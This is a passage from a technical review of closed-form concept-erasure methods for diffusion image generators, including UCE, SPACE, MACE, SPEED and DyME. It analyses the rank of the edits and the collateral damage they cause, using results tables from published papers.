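The bracket contains only text embeddings, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it is the same for all 32 key and value matrices. Editing all 32 therefore has the same effect as keeping the original matrices and replacing every text embedding $x$ with $x+(c^*-c)(a\cdot x)$ before it reaches the U-Net. The total rank of the edit is 32, but the change it makes depends on only one input direction, $a$.

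This form also shows how to undo the edit from the input side. Suppose the edit moves the target exactly to its anchor, which means that $a\cdot c=1$. Then the embedding

$$x=c-\frac{c^*-c}{a\cdot c^*}$$

produces exactly the keys and values that the target's name used to produce. It exists unless $a\cdot c^*=0$. The vector $(1,-1)$ that brought the target back in the earlier two-dimensional example is a case of this formula.

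### Where the damage falls

A small example shows how much the choice of protection matters when the rank stays the same. Let $W$ be the $2\times2$ identity and let the edit send the target $c=(1,0)$ to zero. There are two other concepts, $p=(0.6,0.8)$ and $q=(0,1)$. If the experimenter preserves $p$ and forgets $q$, then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad c^\top M^{-1}=(1,\,-0.75),\qquad \Delta W=-\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

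If we instead use TIME's general penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, then $M$ is diagonal with entries 1.1 and 0.1, and the update is $(0.91,0)$. The last column of the table combines both protections, as UCE does.

| Embedding | Before | $p$ preserved | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $c$ | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.09, 0) | (0.13, 0) |
| $p$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.8) | (0.53, 0.8) |
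| $q$ | (0, 1) | (0.75, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.56, 1) |

All three updates have rank one. Preserving $p$ leaves it unchanged but moves $q$ by 0.75, while the penalty moves $p$ by about 0.55 and leaves $q$ unchanged. Using both moves $p$ only slightly, but $q$ still moves by 0.56.

The concept $q$ suffers in the first edit because the update must ignore $p$. Its input direction has to be at right angles to $p$, and in two dimensions the only such direction has a component along $q$. A space of 768 dimensions leaves much more room, but an unlisted concept can still lie along whatever direction the edit ends up reading. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, give the general rule for a single target. The shift of another embedding $p$, relative to the shift of the target, is

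$$\frac{|c^\top M^{-1}p|}{|c^\top M^{-1}c|}.$$

With the penalty alone, this ratio is 0.6 for $p$, which is its cosine with the target.

### Erasing one object at a time

The best-known test of such edits uses Imagenette. Gandikota and colleagues erased each of its ten classes separately, generated 500 images per class and counted how often a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the object. They didn't specify any concepts to preserve, because they wanted to see how much an edit interferes with other concepts by default. Each edit therefore effectively used TIME's formula.

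Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. The version of ESD that fine-tunes everything except cross-attention, with no limit on rank, left 12.6% of the erased objects recognisable and cut accuracy on the other classes to 63.2%. In this test, rank-one edits to the text matrices erased more and did less damage to the other classes than fine-tuning most of the network.

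Accuracy fell to 0.0% for five classes, including French horns (from 99.6%), but only to 14.8% for garbage trucks (from 85.4%) and 8.4% for churches (from 73.8%). Those two didn't start from unusually high accuracy, so something else must make them harder to erase. Words such as "truck" may keep much of their meaning after the edit, or the anchor's output may still lead to similar pictures. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the concept of a garbage truck has more dimensions than that of a French horn.

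The classifier recognised cassette players in only 15.6% of the unedited model's images, so the score of 0.0% after editing is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that labels such as "cassette player" and "tape player" overlap. When they merged such labels and used a fixed anchor for each object, they found that UCE did poorly on cassette players and golf balls, which Gandikota and colleagues had scored at 0.0% and 0.8%.

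The preserved accuracy is also a limited measure of collateral damage. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly on average after the edits, and fell only when chainsaws were erased. This is good evidence that the model could still draw the other nine objects, but it doesn't show that their pictures stayed the same, because a classifier can recognise a golf ball even if the grass, the lighting or the ball's colour has changed.

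### Names with several tokens

A two-word name such as "golf ball" still gives a rank-one edit, even though it has more than one token and the encoder gives each token its own embedding. Gandikota and colleagues edit only the target's last token, which they align with the anchor's last token. The released code, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, also selects the embedding of the last token in the phrase. The Vision Unlearning library's version, adapted from that code, collects one last-token embedding per concept.

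Zhang and colleagues say this is why the model could still draw golf balls after the edit. The edit replaces "ball" with "sphere" but leaves "golf", so the model in effect receives "golf sphere" and draws something that looks like a golf ball. When they edited every token in the name, which gives the edit more directions, recognition of golf balls fell from 12.0% to 2.0%. The loss of accuracy on other concepts also shrank, from 20.8 to 16.2 points.

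The second direction in the golf ball edit comes from English using two words for the object, so the result doesn't show that the concept has two dimensions, even though it resembles a rank sweep. If a language had a single short word for a golf ball, a rank-one edit could cover the whole name. The rank of a closed-form edit can thus depend on spelling, since a long or unusual surname may be split into several tokens while "cat" is one.

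The code's settings can also affect the rank. The Vision Unlearning version has an option called `expand_prompts`, which is on by default but not explained in the documentation. If it edits the concept inside several phrases, such as "a photo of a church" and "a picture of a church", each phrase adds an embedding and can raise the rank by one. The reliable way to find the rank of a released UCE edit is to compute it from the finished weights.

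The same word has different embeddings in different prompts because the text encoder adds positional information and mixes each token with others in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why closed-form edits never preserve other concepts perfectly, since the constraint holds only for the listed embeddings and not for the same words in a new sentence. Likewise, the formula moves the listed embedding of a target such as "church" to its anchor, but "church" in a longer prompt moves only as far as its overlap with $a$ allows. A rank-one edit that works across many prompts is therefore evidence that the word's embeddings share a large component. This evidence about dimension applies only to the text encoder's output for one word, and it doesn't show how those embeddings differ.

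### Sparse weights: another kind of small edit

An edit can also be small in the sense that it leaves few weights in use. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) extend UCE with SPACE, which makes the edited key and value matrices sparse, with most entries equal to zero. They do this because closed-form edits often fail on SDXL, whose key and value matrices have 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

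SPACE takes UCE's objective, including the general penalty, and adds

$$\lambda_{\text{s}}\sum_{i,j}|W'_{ij}|,$$

where $W'$ is the edited matrix. This term charges for the absolute size of every entry, which makes it worthwhile to set small entries to exactly zero. The new objective has no one-step solution. SPACE instead repeats a simple cycle: it takes a step that reduces UCE's part of the objective, then moves every entry a fixed distance towards zero and sets to zero any entry that would cross it. A thousand cycles on SDXL take less than two minutes and leave 80% to 90% of the entries at zero.

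The penalty applies to the edited matrix $W'$, not to the update $\Delta W$, so only the matrix becomes sparse. Setting an entry of 0.3 to zero requires an update of −0.3. If 85% of the entries of $W'$ are zero, $\Delta W$ must be nonzero wherever those entries were nonzero before the edit. Novello and Tonello don't report the rank of $\Delta W$, but there is no reason to expect it to be low.

SPACE limits which weights the model still uses. The SPACE paper describes this as confining the concept to a "lower-dimensional subspace", but sparsity doesn't imply low dimension. The $768\times768$ identity matrix is 99.9% zeros and has full rank, while a matrix of ones has no zeros and rank one.

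The next table shows their results for erasing Van Gogh's style from SDXL. Each cell gives the CLIP score and then the CLIP accuracy, in percent. The edit should lower only Van Gogh's figures.

| Style | Unedited SDXL | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | 33.81 / 100 | 33.56 / 86 | 30.00 / 72 |
| Monet | 33.67 / 100 | 33.60 / 94 | 31.88 / 88 |
| Picasso | 34.06 / 100 | 33.68 / 98 | 27.85 / 58 |
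| Watercolour | 36.20 / 100 | 35.94 / 98 | 33.93 / 92 |
| Hokusai | 32.49 / 100 | 32.45 / 100 | 31.70 / 100 |
| Warhol | 35.53 / 98 | 35.52 / 96 | 30.99 / 74 |

UCE barely affected Van Gogh's CLIP score, and SPACE lowered it by 3.8 points. But SPACE lowered Picasso's score by 6.2 points, although Picasso was not an erasure target, and Warhol's score also fell more than Van Gogh's. These results are hard to reconcile with Novello and Tonello's claim that SPACE achieves the best trade-off between erasure and preservation.

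They checked that sparsity causes the stronger erasure. When they ran the same thousand cycles with $\lambda_{\text{s}}=0$, the images stayed close to UCE's and Van Gogh's style remained. Giving more weight to UCE's erasing term didn't help either, because images stopped matching their prompts before any setting worked well. They didn't run a control that makes the matrices equally sparse without naming a target. If that also weakened Van Gogh's and Picasso's styles, much of the effect would come from general damage to the way SDXL processes artists' names. Hokusai's accuracy of 100% suggests that the damage isn't uniform, so the target may still matter.

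A sweep over $\lambda_{\text{s}}$ suggests the same trade-off. Novello and Tonello tested 142 prompts associated with nudity on Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of SDXL. The unedited model produced 78 images with nudity, which SPACE reduced to 48 at the weakest setting and 19 at the strongest. On prompts without nudity, the kernel inception distance, which is related to FID and measures how much a set of images has changed, rose from 0.004 to 0.011.

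The two edits rank differently again by storage. Novello and Tonello report 630 MB for the matrices that UCE modifies and 188 MB for SPACE's, but SPACE's edit is smaller only if one stores the edited matrices themselves. A user who already has SDXL could instead use the factorisation above to store a single-target UCE edit as the two vectors $c^*-c$ and $a$, which contain 4,096 numbers in total.

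The factorisation also casts doubt on the explanation that UCE fails on SDXL because a concept's information is spread over so many parameters, since UCE applies the same change to the text embeddings however many matrices take them as input. UCE could be weak on SDXL because of the larger model's text embeddings, for example if the name's embedding varies more between prompts. Measuring how much the embeddings of "Van Gogh" in the test prompts overlap with $a$ would help to decide between these explanations.

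### Closed-form edits on newer generators

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) applied closed-form edits to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. Infinity is an autoregressive model, which predicts an image piece by piece, from coarse to fine, instead of removing noise. They built UCE's edited list from the tokens of each concept's name and used the empty token as the anchor, so the edit to each matrix can have a rank as high as the number of tokens. They also tested LocoEdit, which uses TIME's formula but edits only the layers that seem most relevant. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, they chose three layers by switching off the keys and values in different places and finding where the CLIP score fell most.

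LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified each picture by the object or style it showed. Kumar and colleagues report the share of pictures in which LLaVA did not recognise the erased concept. This can be misleading because LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited FLUX's pictures, so FLUX would score 68.2% for erasure before any edit. The table therefore gives the percentage of pictures in which LLaVA still recognised the concept, alongside the unedited model's percentage.

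| Model | Erased object: unedited / UCE / LocoEdit | Other objects: unedited / UCE / LocoEdit | Erased style: unedited / UCE / LocoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 / 15.6 / 62.1 | 94.3 / 82.2 / 85.8 | 62.1 / 38.2 / 58.5 |
| FLUX | 95.3 / 12.6 / 64.3 | 95.3 / 82.3 / 91.2 | 31.8 / 32.6 / 33.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6 / 27.5 / 14.3 | 95.6 / 69.3 / 68.1 | 38.8 / 31.4 / 18.7 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4 / 24.7 / 11.3 | 96.4 / 69.4 / 70.5 | 63.2 / 23.3 / 19.9 |

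UCE still removes most objects from these models, but it leaves more of them than it did on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and recognition of other objects falls by 12 to 27 points. The comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.4 is rough because the objects and the classifier are different. On FLUX, neither edit visibly changed style.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, deeper blocks receive text vectors that aren't on the formula's lists. The formula's guarantee doesn't apply in those blocks, and the edits to all the matrices no longer amount to one change to the text. But UCE erased objects better on these two models than on Infinity, whose text embeddings stay fixed throughout generation, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Changes in the text vectors therefore can't fully explain how UCE's performance differs between models.

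The pooled embedding, FLUX's second route for text, may matter more for style. Kumar and colleagues' method, BLOCK, replaces the layer through which text enters the model with a network whose features they can redirect one by one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, they also had to replace the layer that processes the pooled embedding, which UCE doesn't edit. With BLOCK, LLaVA recognised the erased style in only 11.4% of FLUX's pictures, so a style can largely be erased from FLUX. But BLOCK differs from UCE in many other ways, so measuring how much the pooled route matters would require an experiment that adds it to UCE.

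Rank per matrix doesn't predict how well an edit erases a concept. In LocoEdit's experiments on FLUX, editing three layers left the erased object recognisable in 64.3% of pictures, compared with 12.6% when UCE edited all layers, although the limit on each matrix's rank was the same. On Infinity, the edit to fewer layers erased more. The number of layers isn't the only possible cause of these differences, because the two methods also protect other concepts differently.

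Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten concepts with UCE, either by solving for all of them together or by applying the formula again for each new one. If every name has one token, both procedures change each matrix by an update of rank at most ten. But the combined score for erasure and preservation fell much more sharply when they edited one concept at a time, because each new solution starts from weights that the earlier edits changed.

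Zhang and colleagues suggest instead editing the first layer of the text encoder, where each token has one fixed vector, before the encoder adds position or context. Their method also requires that the update have no effect on the main directions of the preserved embeddings, rather than only penalising changes to them. In their tests on FLUX, images of untargeted concepts had an average LPIPS of 0.058 with this method and 0.118 with UCE, though UCE did slightly better for the tench. When only one embedding is edited, their formula also gives a rank-one update.

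## Erasing many concepts at once: accumulated rank and collateral damage

A closed-form edit can gain one rank for every name it erases, so erasing hundreds of names can produce an update of very high rank. In published results, edits with the same bound on their rank range from nearly harmless to ruinous, depending mostly on how they protect other concepts. The results don't show edits working well until the directions run out, as one might expect if each concept took up one direction.

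### A thousand artists

Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase some of 1,000 artists in a single edit while preserving the rest. They then generated images from ordinary MS-COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 5 | 995 | 31.25 | 0.08 | 14.30 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
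| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

Erasing artists changes the model's images long before it makes them worse. LPIPS rises steadily from the first erasure, while the CLIP score and FID stay close to the original model's until 100 artists have been erased. Somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures, the images largely stop matching their captions.

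Rank is one possible explanation for the collapse. The key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 inputs, with 320 outputs in five layers, 640 in another five and 1,280 in the remaining six. (These sizes total 19.2 million weights, consistent with the 19 million that Novello and Tonello report for version 1.5.) The largest possible rank is therefore 320, 640 or 768, depending on the layer. With 500 artists, the update can already have full rank in the ten matrices with 320 outputs.

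But the preserved list shrinks as the erased list grows, so the table can't separate the two causes. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a "critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities. They also erased ten artists while varying the number preserved, and measured the change to 100 artists on neither list. Interference nearly vanished once the preserved list reached 500, though the bound on the rank was the same throughout.

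Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, used UCE to erase 100 artists while preserving only 100 others. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to 19.17 and the FID rose to 77.72. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists and preserved 900, the scores were 30.08 and 15.09. The artists and settings differ, but the scores of the unedited models agree closely. With one embedding per artist, the update in both experiments has a rank of at most 100, well below the limit of even the narrowest matrix, so the collapse doesn't require a full-rank edit.

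A simple calculation shows how the balance between the lists could matter. Suppose that every text embedding is the sum of a part common to all of them and an individual part of the same length, and that all these parts are at right angles. The edit sends $n$ names to one anchor and leaves $p$ other names exactly where they were, using the smallest possible update. An embedding on neither list then moves by

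$$\frac{n}{n+p+1}$$

times the average of the $n$ shifts that the edit was meant to make. The share is 0.10 with 100 names erased and 900 preserved, and 0.50 with 100 erased and 100 preserved. It is also 0.50 with 500 erased and 500 preserved, where UCE's scores were nearly as bad. Preserving more names teaches the edit, in effect, to ignore the common part. A thousand embeddings can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so the formula is only a rough guide to the table.

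The balance of the lists is only part of the explanation. Gandikota and colleagues also erased all ten Imagenette classes together without preserving any concepts, yet the CLIP score on ordinary captions was still 31.02, and the classifier recognised the erased objects in only 4.0% of pictures. Ten unrelated objects may share too little for their shifts to add up, whereas erasing a list of artists means making nearly the same shift many times.

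Different kinds of edit can also be combined without much interference. One joint UCE edit erased artistic styles, reduced gender imbalance among people shown in various professions, and suppressed nudity. It reduced detections of nudity by 58%, compared with 49% for an edit aimed at nudity alone. The average deviation from equal gender ratios was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for an edit aimed at gender balance alone and 0.67 for the unedited model.

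### A trace of the target in other words

MACE erases up to 100 concepts with a mixture of closed-form edits and trained adapters. Its first step deals with the words around the target, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. In "an airplane above the coast", for example, the embedding of "coast" also contains information about the airplane. Lu and colleagues show that such information can be enough for the model to draw the object. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

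MACE changes the key and value matrices so that the surrounding words lose this trace. Let $f_i$ be the embedding of "coast" in the prompt about an airplane, and $g_i$ its embedding when "sky" replaces "airplane". The new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\sum_i\|W'f_i-Wg_i\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\|W'p_j-Wp_j\|^2 ,$$

where the $p_j$ are embeddings to preserve, taken by default from MS-COCO captions. The formula has the same form as UCE's, but the target's own name isn't on the list of embeddings to edit.

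In a test on 100 celebrities, this step alone reduced the share of pictures in which a face classifier recognised the celebrity from 96.5% to 67.8%. A prompt can therefore call up a person through input directions other than the embedding of their name. A rank-one edit based on the name can work perfectly on that embedding and still leave the person's identity in the rest of the prompt.

This doesn't prove that a celebrity occupies many dimensions. If the encoder adds the same vector to every later word, one input direction is enough to detect the trace in all of them. If the trace differs from word to word, a complete edit may need more than one. The singular values of the differences $f_i-g_i$ would help distinguish these cases, but Lu and colleagues don't report them.

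### One adapter for each concept

In its second step, MACE trains a separate LoRA adapter for each target. The adapters have rank one in every experiment, whether the target is a cat, a celebrity, a painter's style or one of four terms for sexual content. For each target, Lu and colleagues generate eight images and use a segmentation program to find where the target appears. Training then reduces the attention that this region pays to the tokens of the target's name:

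$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_l\|A^i_{t,l}\odot M\|^2 .$$

Here $S$ contains the positions of the name's tokens, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ in layer $l$ at timestep $t$, and $M$ is a mask that keeps only the region containing the target. SuPLoRA has a similar loss, and in both cases training can succeed without removing all the information the model stores about a person's face.

Training concentrates on timesteps between 200 and 400, towards the end of generation. Timestep 500 is sampled less than a hundredth as often as timestep 300. Early in generation, a picture of Bill Clinton could still become a picture of any man called Bill. By the later steps the person's identity is fixed, so an edit there should do less damage to images of other people who share the name.

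The third step merges the adapters. Adding them up is the obvious method, but Lu and colleagues argue that adapters trained separately will interfere. Their alternative is another least-squares problem. For each concept, it asks the merged matrix to reproduce the output of that concept's own adapter on embeddings from prompts about that concept. If $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for concept $i$ and $c_{ij}$ are those embeddings, the merged matrix $W^*$ minimises

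$$\sum_i\sum_j\|W^*c_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)c_{ij}\|^2+\lambda_2\sum_j\|W^*p_j-Wp_j\|^2 .$$

A sum of 100 rank-one adapters has rank at most 100. The merged update can exceed that limit because its rank can grow with the number of embeddings $c_{ij}$ in the first sum. "Rank one" therefore describes only the individual adapters that MACE trains.

The next table gives the results of erasing 100 celebrities with different parts of the method. The last two columns show how often the classifier recognised the people concerned.

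| Version | Erased celebrities (%) | Preserved celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48 | 93.88 |
| First step only | 67.79 | 85.05 |
| With adapters, weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 |
| With adapters, least-squares merging | 18.70 | 61.78 |
| The same, with training on late timesteps | 4.31 | 84.56 |

Merging by least squares instead of simple addition nearly doubled recognition of the preserved celebrities, which supports the objection to addition. But it also left many more of the erased celebrities recognisable, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker edit. Training on late timesteps then improved both preservation and erasure, which a change in strength alone could not do.

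The weighted sum also suggests that the adapters largely repeat one another. Its weights add up to one, so if they are equal, each of the 100 adapters acts at a hundredth of its strength. If the adapters had nothing in common, no celebrity should have changed much, but nearly all the erased celebrities disappeared, along with most of those meant to be preserved. Most likely, the adapters overlap enough to form a strong combined edit against famous faces in general. This would fit a shared detector for celebrities better than a separate direction for each person. Calculating the overlaps between the adapters would test this directly.

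Editing the key and value matrices together worked best. Adapters on the value matrices alone left 0.8% of the erased celebrities recognisable after the usual 50 training steps, but cut recognition of the preserved ones to 38.7%. Adapters on the key matrices alone did much less damage to the preserved celebrities, 80.5% of whom were still recognisable, but left 12.7% of the erased ones recognisable.

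On 100 artistic styles, MACE lowered the CLIP score for the erased artists from 29.63 to 22.59, and for the retained artists only from 28.90 to 28.58. ESD, applied to the cross-attention layers, lowered both groups' scores to about 21. Part of MACE's advantage comes from the test, because the retained artists and celebrities are the same ones that MACE uses to protect its edit, whereas ESD has no such list. MACE also uses MS-COCO to protect its edit, but its CLIP score on captions from that dataset was no better than ESD's (29.51 against 29.52, both down from 31.34).

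MACE's settings also have to change with the number of targets. The weight on the preserved celebrities is 0.8 when it erases one person, then 5, 8 and 20 when it erases 5, 10 and 100. The increase would make sense if a longer list of erasures outweighs a fixed list of preserved concepts. Even so, Lu and colleagues report that the balance between erasure and preservation worsens from 10 celebrities to 100, and they expect this to limit attempts to erase thousands.

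### How much room the preserved concepts leave

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, blame the damage from UCE on its objective, which accepts some error on the preserved concepts in return for a larger gain on the erased ones. SPEED rules out this exchange. It allows only updates that read directions on which the preserved embeddings have no component. These directions form the null space of the preserved set, and with embeddings of width $d$ their number is

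$$d-\operatorname{rank}(C_0),$$

where the columns of $C_0$ are the preserved embeddings. Each new concept uses up one more direction unless its embedding is a combination of those already listed. With 100 preserved celebrities, at least 668 of the 768 directions remain. With 768 independent embeddings, there is no room for any edit at all.

The number of free directions isn't the only thing that matters. Let $c$ be a target embedding of length 1, and let $Pc$ be the part of it that lies in the null space. The shortest input vector that reads the target at full strength and ignores everything on the list is

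$$a=\frac{Pc}{\|Pc\|^2},\qquad \|a\|=\frac{1}{\|Pc\|}.$$

If only a tenth of the target's length lies outside the span of the preserved concepts, $a$ has to be ten times as long as the target, and a concept that isn't on the list can move a great deal. A weaker erasure would allow a smaller update, and SPEED does penalize large updates. A target close to the preserved concepts is therefore hard to erase fully without affecting unlisted concepts, even when the target has only one dimension and hundreds of directions are free.

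Li and colleagues also claim to prove that UCE always does some damage to the preserved concepts. The proof doesn't hold when every preserved embedding is at right angles to every target, because UCE's update then leaves the preserved embeddings unaffected. Real text embeddings overlap, so their criticism of UCE still holds in practice.

For art styles, Li and colleagues started from a list of 1,734 artists, which can easily fill 768 dimensions. A common remedy is to treat small singular values as zero, which frees some directions but no longer protects the concepts exactly. SPEED still does this, and adds three changes to the preserved list:

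- It first calculates how far an unprotected erasure would move each preserved concept, and drops those that would move less than average.
- It adds ten slightly altered copies of each remaining concept. The alterations lie along the direction to which the weight matrix responds least, so the copies keep nearly the same meaning and take up little extra room.
- It requires the outputs for the marker that begins every prompt and for the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, because every picture depends on them.

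They tested these changes by erasing Van Gogh and measuring the average FID between the original and edited pictures for four other artists. The plain null-space edit gave 50.4. Fixing the start marker and empty prompt reduced this to 48.2, dropping the less affected concepts to 38.0, and adding the altered copies to 29.4. With ordinary random noise in place of the chosen alterations, the figure was 32.6.

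Shortening the list of protected concepts preserved the other artists better and also erased Van Gogh more thoroughly, lowering the Van Gogh CLIP score from 27.20 to 26.68. This is what one would expect if the longer list had left too little room for an accurate edit.

### A hundred celebrities at the same rank

Li and colleagues compared UCE, MACE and SPEED on the celebrities from Lu and colleagues' experiment. The preserved list always contained the same 100 people, which removes the confound in UCE's table of artists. The three numbers in each cell are for 10, 50 and 100 erased celebrities.

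| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Preserved celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.0 / 93.1 / 90.2 | 89.7 | 26.53 |
| UCE | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 71.2 / 31.9 / 20.9 | 24.07 / 13.45 / 13.49 |
| MACE | 1.6 / 3.4 / 4.8 | 87.7 / 84.3 / 80.2 | 26.36 / 25.45 / 24.80 |
| SPEED | 1.8 / 3.5 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 88.5 / 85.5 | 26.47 / 26.46 / 26.22 |

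UCE's damage still grows quickly with the number of erasures when the list of preserved concepts is held fixed. Its perfect erasure scores are weak evidence of targeted erasure, because a model that has largely stopped following prompts will also fail to draw the erased celebrities.

SPEED's update contains the factor $(C_*-C_1)C_1^\top$, where the columns of $C_1$ are the targets and those of $C_*$ are their anchors. Its rank is therefore at most the number of targets, as is the rank of UCE's update. With 100 targets, UCE left 20.9% of the preserved celebrities recognisable and SPEED left 85.5%. UCE still had at least 668 free directions, so a lack of them can't explain why it preserved so few celebrities.

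The comparison with UCE is imperfect because SPEED edits only the value matrices, while UCE edits the keys as well. Li and colleagues also ran UCE with its default settings, and different weights on the two lists might have reduced UCE's damage. The evidence that SPEED beats MACE is weaker than the evidence that both beat UCE. Each figure for the preserved celebrities comes from 500 pictures, so the gap of 5.3 points at 100 erasures has a standard error of about 2.4 points, even if the pictures were independent. SPEED's clearest advantage over MACE is speed, since it erased all 100 celebrities in 5 seconds while MACE took 29 minutes.

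Zhang and colleagues' double projections impose a constraint similar to SPEED's. Both methods protect only concepts that are on the list of concepts to preserve, or close to one that is.

### Which neighbours suffer

If a single target $c$ has the anchor $c_*$, SPEED's measure of how far an unprotected erasure moves another concept $c_0$ simplifies to

$$\Delta W\,c_0=\frac{c\cdot c_0}{1+\|c\|^2}\;W(c_*-c).$$

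The concepts at greatest risk are those whose text embeddings overlap most with the target's, which may not be the ones that look most like it. People who share a first name are an obvious case. Lu and colleagues single out Bill Murray as hard to preserve when Bill Clinton is on the erasure list.

Results for painters don't follow artistic similarity closely. Li and colleagues used UCE to erase Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet in turn. The table shows the FID between pictures generated before and after each edit.

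| Artist not erased | Van Gogh erased | Picasso erased | Monet erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | – | 37.6 | 42.3 |
| Picasso | 43.0 | – | 38.7 |
| Monet | 40.5 | 16.7 | – |
| Gauguin | 32.6 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Caravaggio | 61.7 | 59.3 | 56.5 |

Caravaggio, who worked about three centuries before the others, has the highest FID every time. This may reflect the measure more than the edits, because an FID from only 300 pictures depends on how varied an artist's pictures are. Comparing figures within a row is safer. Pictures in Monet's style changed more than twice as much when Van Gogh was erased as when Picasso was, which fits the idea that erasing an artist affects similar artists more. But pictures in the style of Gauguin, who worked beside Van Gogh for a time, changed by the same amount whichever artist was erased.

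Damage can build up quickly as a method erases more cartoon characters. Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey, then Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob. The next table shows the FID for Pikachu, who was never a target, and Snoopy's CLIP score after the last edit. It includes RECE, another closed-form method, and SPM, the rank-one eraser of Lyu and colleagues, with and without the gate that weakens SPM's adapters on other prompts.

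| Method | Pikachu's FID after 1 / 2 / 3 erasures | Snoopy's CLIP score after 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 16.8 / 22.5 / 21.4 | 23.69 |
| UCE | 19.1 / 23.5 / 29.2 | 23.29 |
| SPM | 19.8 / 27.1 / 37.5 | 22.86 |
| SPM without the gate | 26.0 / 42.6 / 66.2 | 21.80 |
| RECE | 22.0 / 26.1 / 40.5 | 18.17 |
| MACE | 65.7 / 91.7 / 110.1 | 19.86 |

Three rank-one adapters are enough to cause serious interference. Going from one adapter to three increased SPM's damage to Pikachu by 40 points without the gate and by 18 points with it. Much of SPM's apparent ability to combine adapters therefore comes from the gate, which weakens them where they aren't needed.

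MACE did far worse with these three cartoon characters than it did with 100 celebrities. Pikachu was not a target, but after the third erasure its CLIP score had fallen from 27.44 to 19.76, about as low as the scores of the three targets. The number of concepts erased, and with it the accumulated rank, is therefore a poor guide to collateral damage.

Some of these differences reflect how strong the edits were. Apart from RECE, the methods that did more damage to Pikachu also gave Snoopy a lower CLIP score. RECE lowered Snoopy's score further than MACE did but changed Pikachu much less, so a lower score doesn't have to come with more damage. Thirty human raters judged the target absent from 98.8% of RECE's pictures and 98.5% of SPEED's, although the two methods' CLIP scores were far apart. Beyond some point, a stronger edit seems to cause more collateral damage without making the character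 any less visible.

### Adapters that switch on only when needed

Another way to stop erasers from interfering with each other is to switch most of them off. Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *DYME*, object that other methods build one fixed model to suppress a whole list of concepts, even though a typical prompt includes only one or two. DyME trains an adapter for every concept on the list and activates only those requested for each image. If the list covers every Disney character and the prompt includes Mickey Mouse, only Mickey's adapter runs.

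Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stays above 90% on their combined measure of erasure and preservation as the list of erased concepts grows, while fixed methods get much worse. The design explains most of this result, because if each picture needs one adapter, the others can't interfere with it, however many there are and whatever directions they use. The result is good evidence against adding up adapters that a prompt doesn't need, but it provides little evidence about whether the concepts themselves occupy separate directions.

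Interference returns when several concepts must be erased from the same picture. Liu and colleagues measured how each adapter changes the output of the cross-attention layers. They found that adapters for similar concepts change it in similar directions, while the directions for unrelated concepts are closer to perpendicular. This is the most direct evidence so far that related erasers share directions, and it supports the suspicion that MACE's celebrity adapters add up to one broad edit.

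DyME tries to separate the adapters with two additions to the training loss. One penalises similar changes in the attention output on the training prompts. The other acts on the weights, so that it doesn't depend on which prompts training happens to include. If $M_i$ describes how adapter $i$ changes the combined effect of a layer's value and output matrices, the condition is

$$M_i^\top M_j+M_j^\top M_i=0 .$$

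This condition guarantees that the two adapters' changes are perpendicular only when both adapters receive the same attention-weighted text vector $u$, because then $u^\top M_i^\top M_ju=0$. Liu and colleagues claim the guarantee for every input, which is too strong. After the first edited layer, the adapters' image features can differ, and so can their attention, so they may receive different vectors $u$ and $v$. The overlap $u^\top M_i^\top M_jv$ then need not be zero. The stricter condition $M_i^\top M_j=0$ would make the changes perpendicular in this case too.

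The stricter condition would also bring back a limit on the number of concepts, this time on the output side. In a layer with 320 outputs, at most 320 adapters can write in mutually perpendicular directions, even if each uses only one. The erased list can therefore outgrow the available output directions, much as SPEED runs out of input directions when the preserved list grows. Both limits arise because the methods require exact separation. The model itself can let related concepts share directions, and DyME's measurements suggest that it does.

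## How the needed edit depends on what counts as removal

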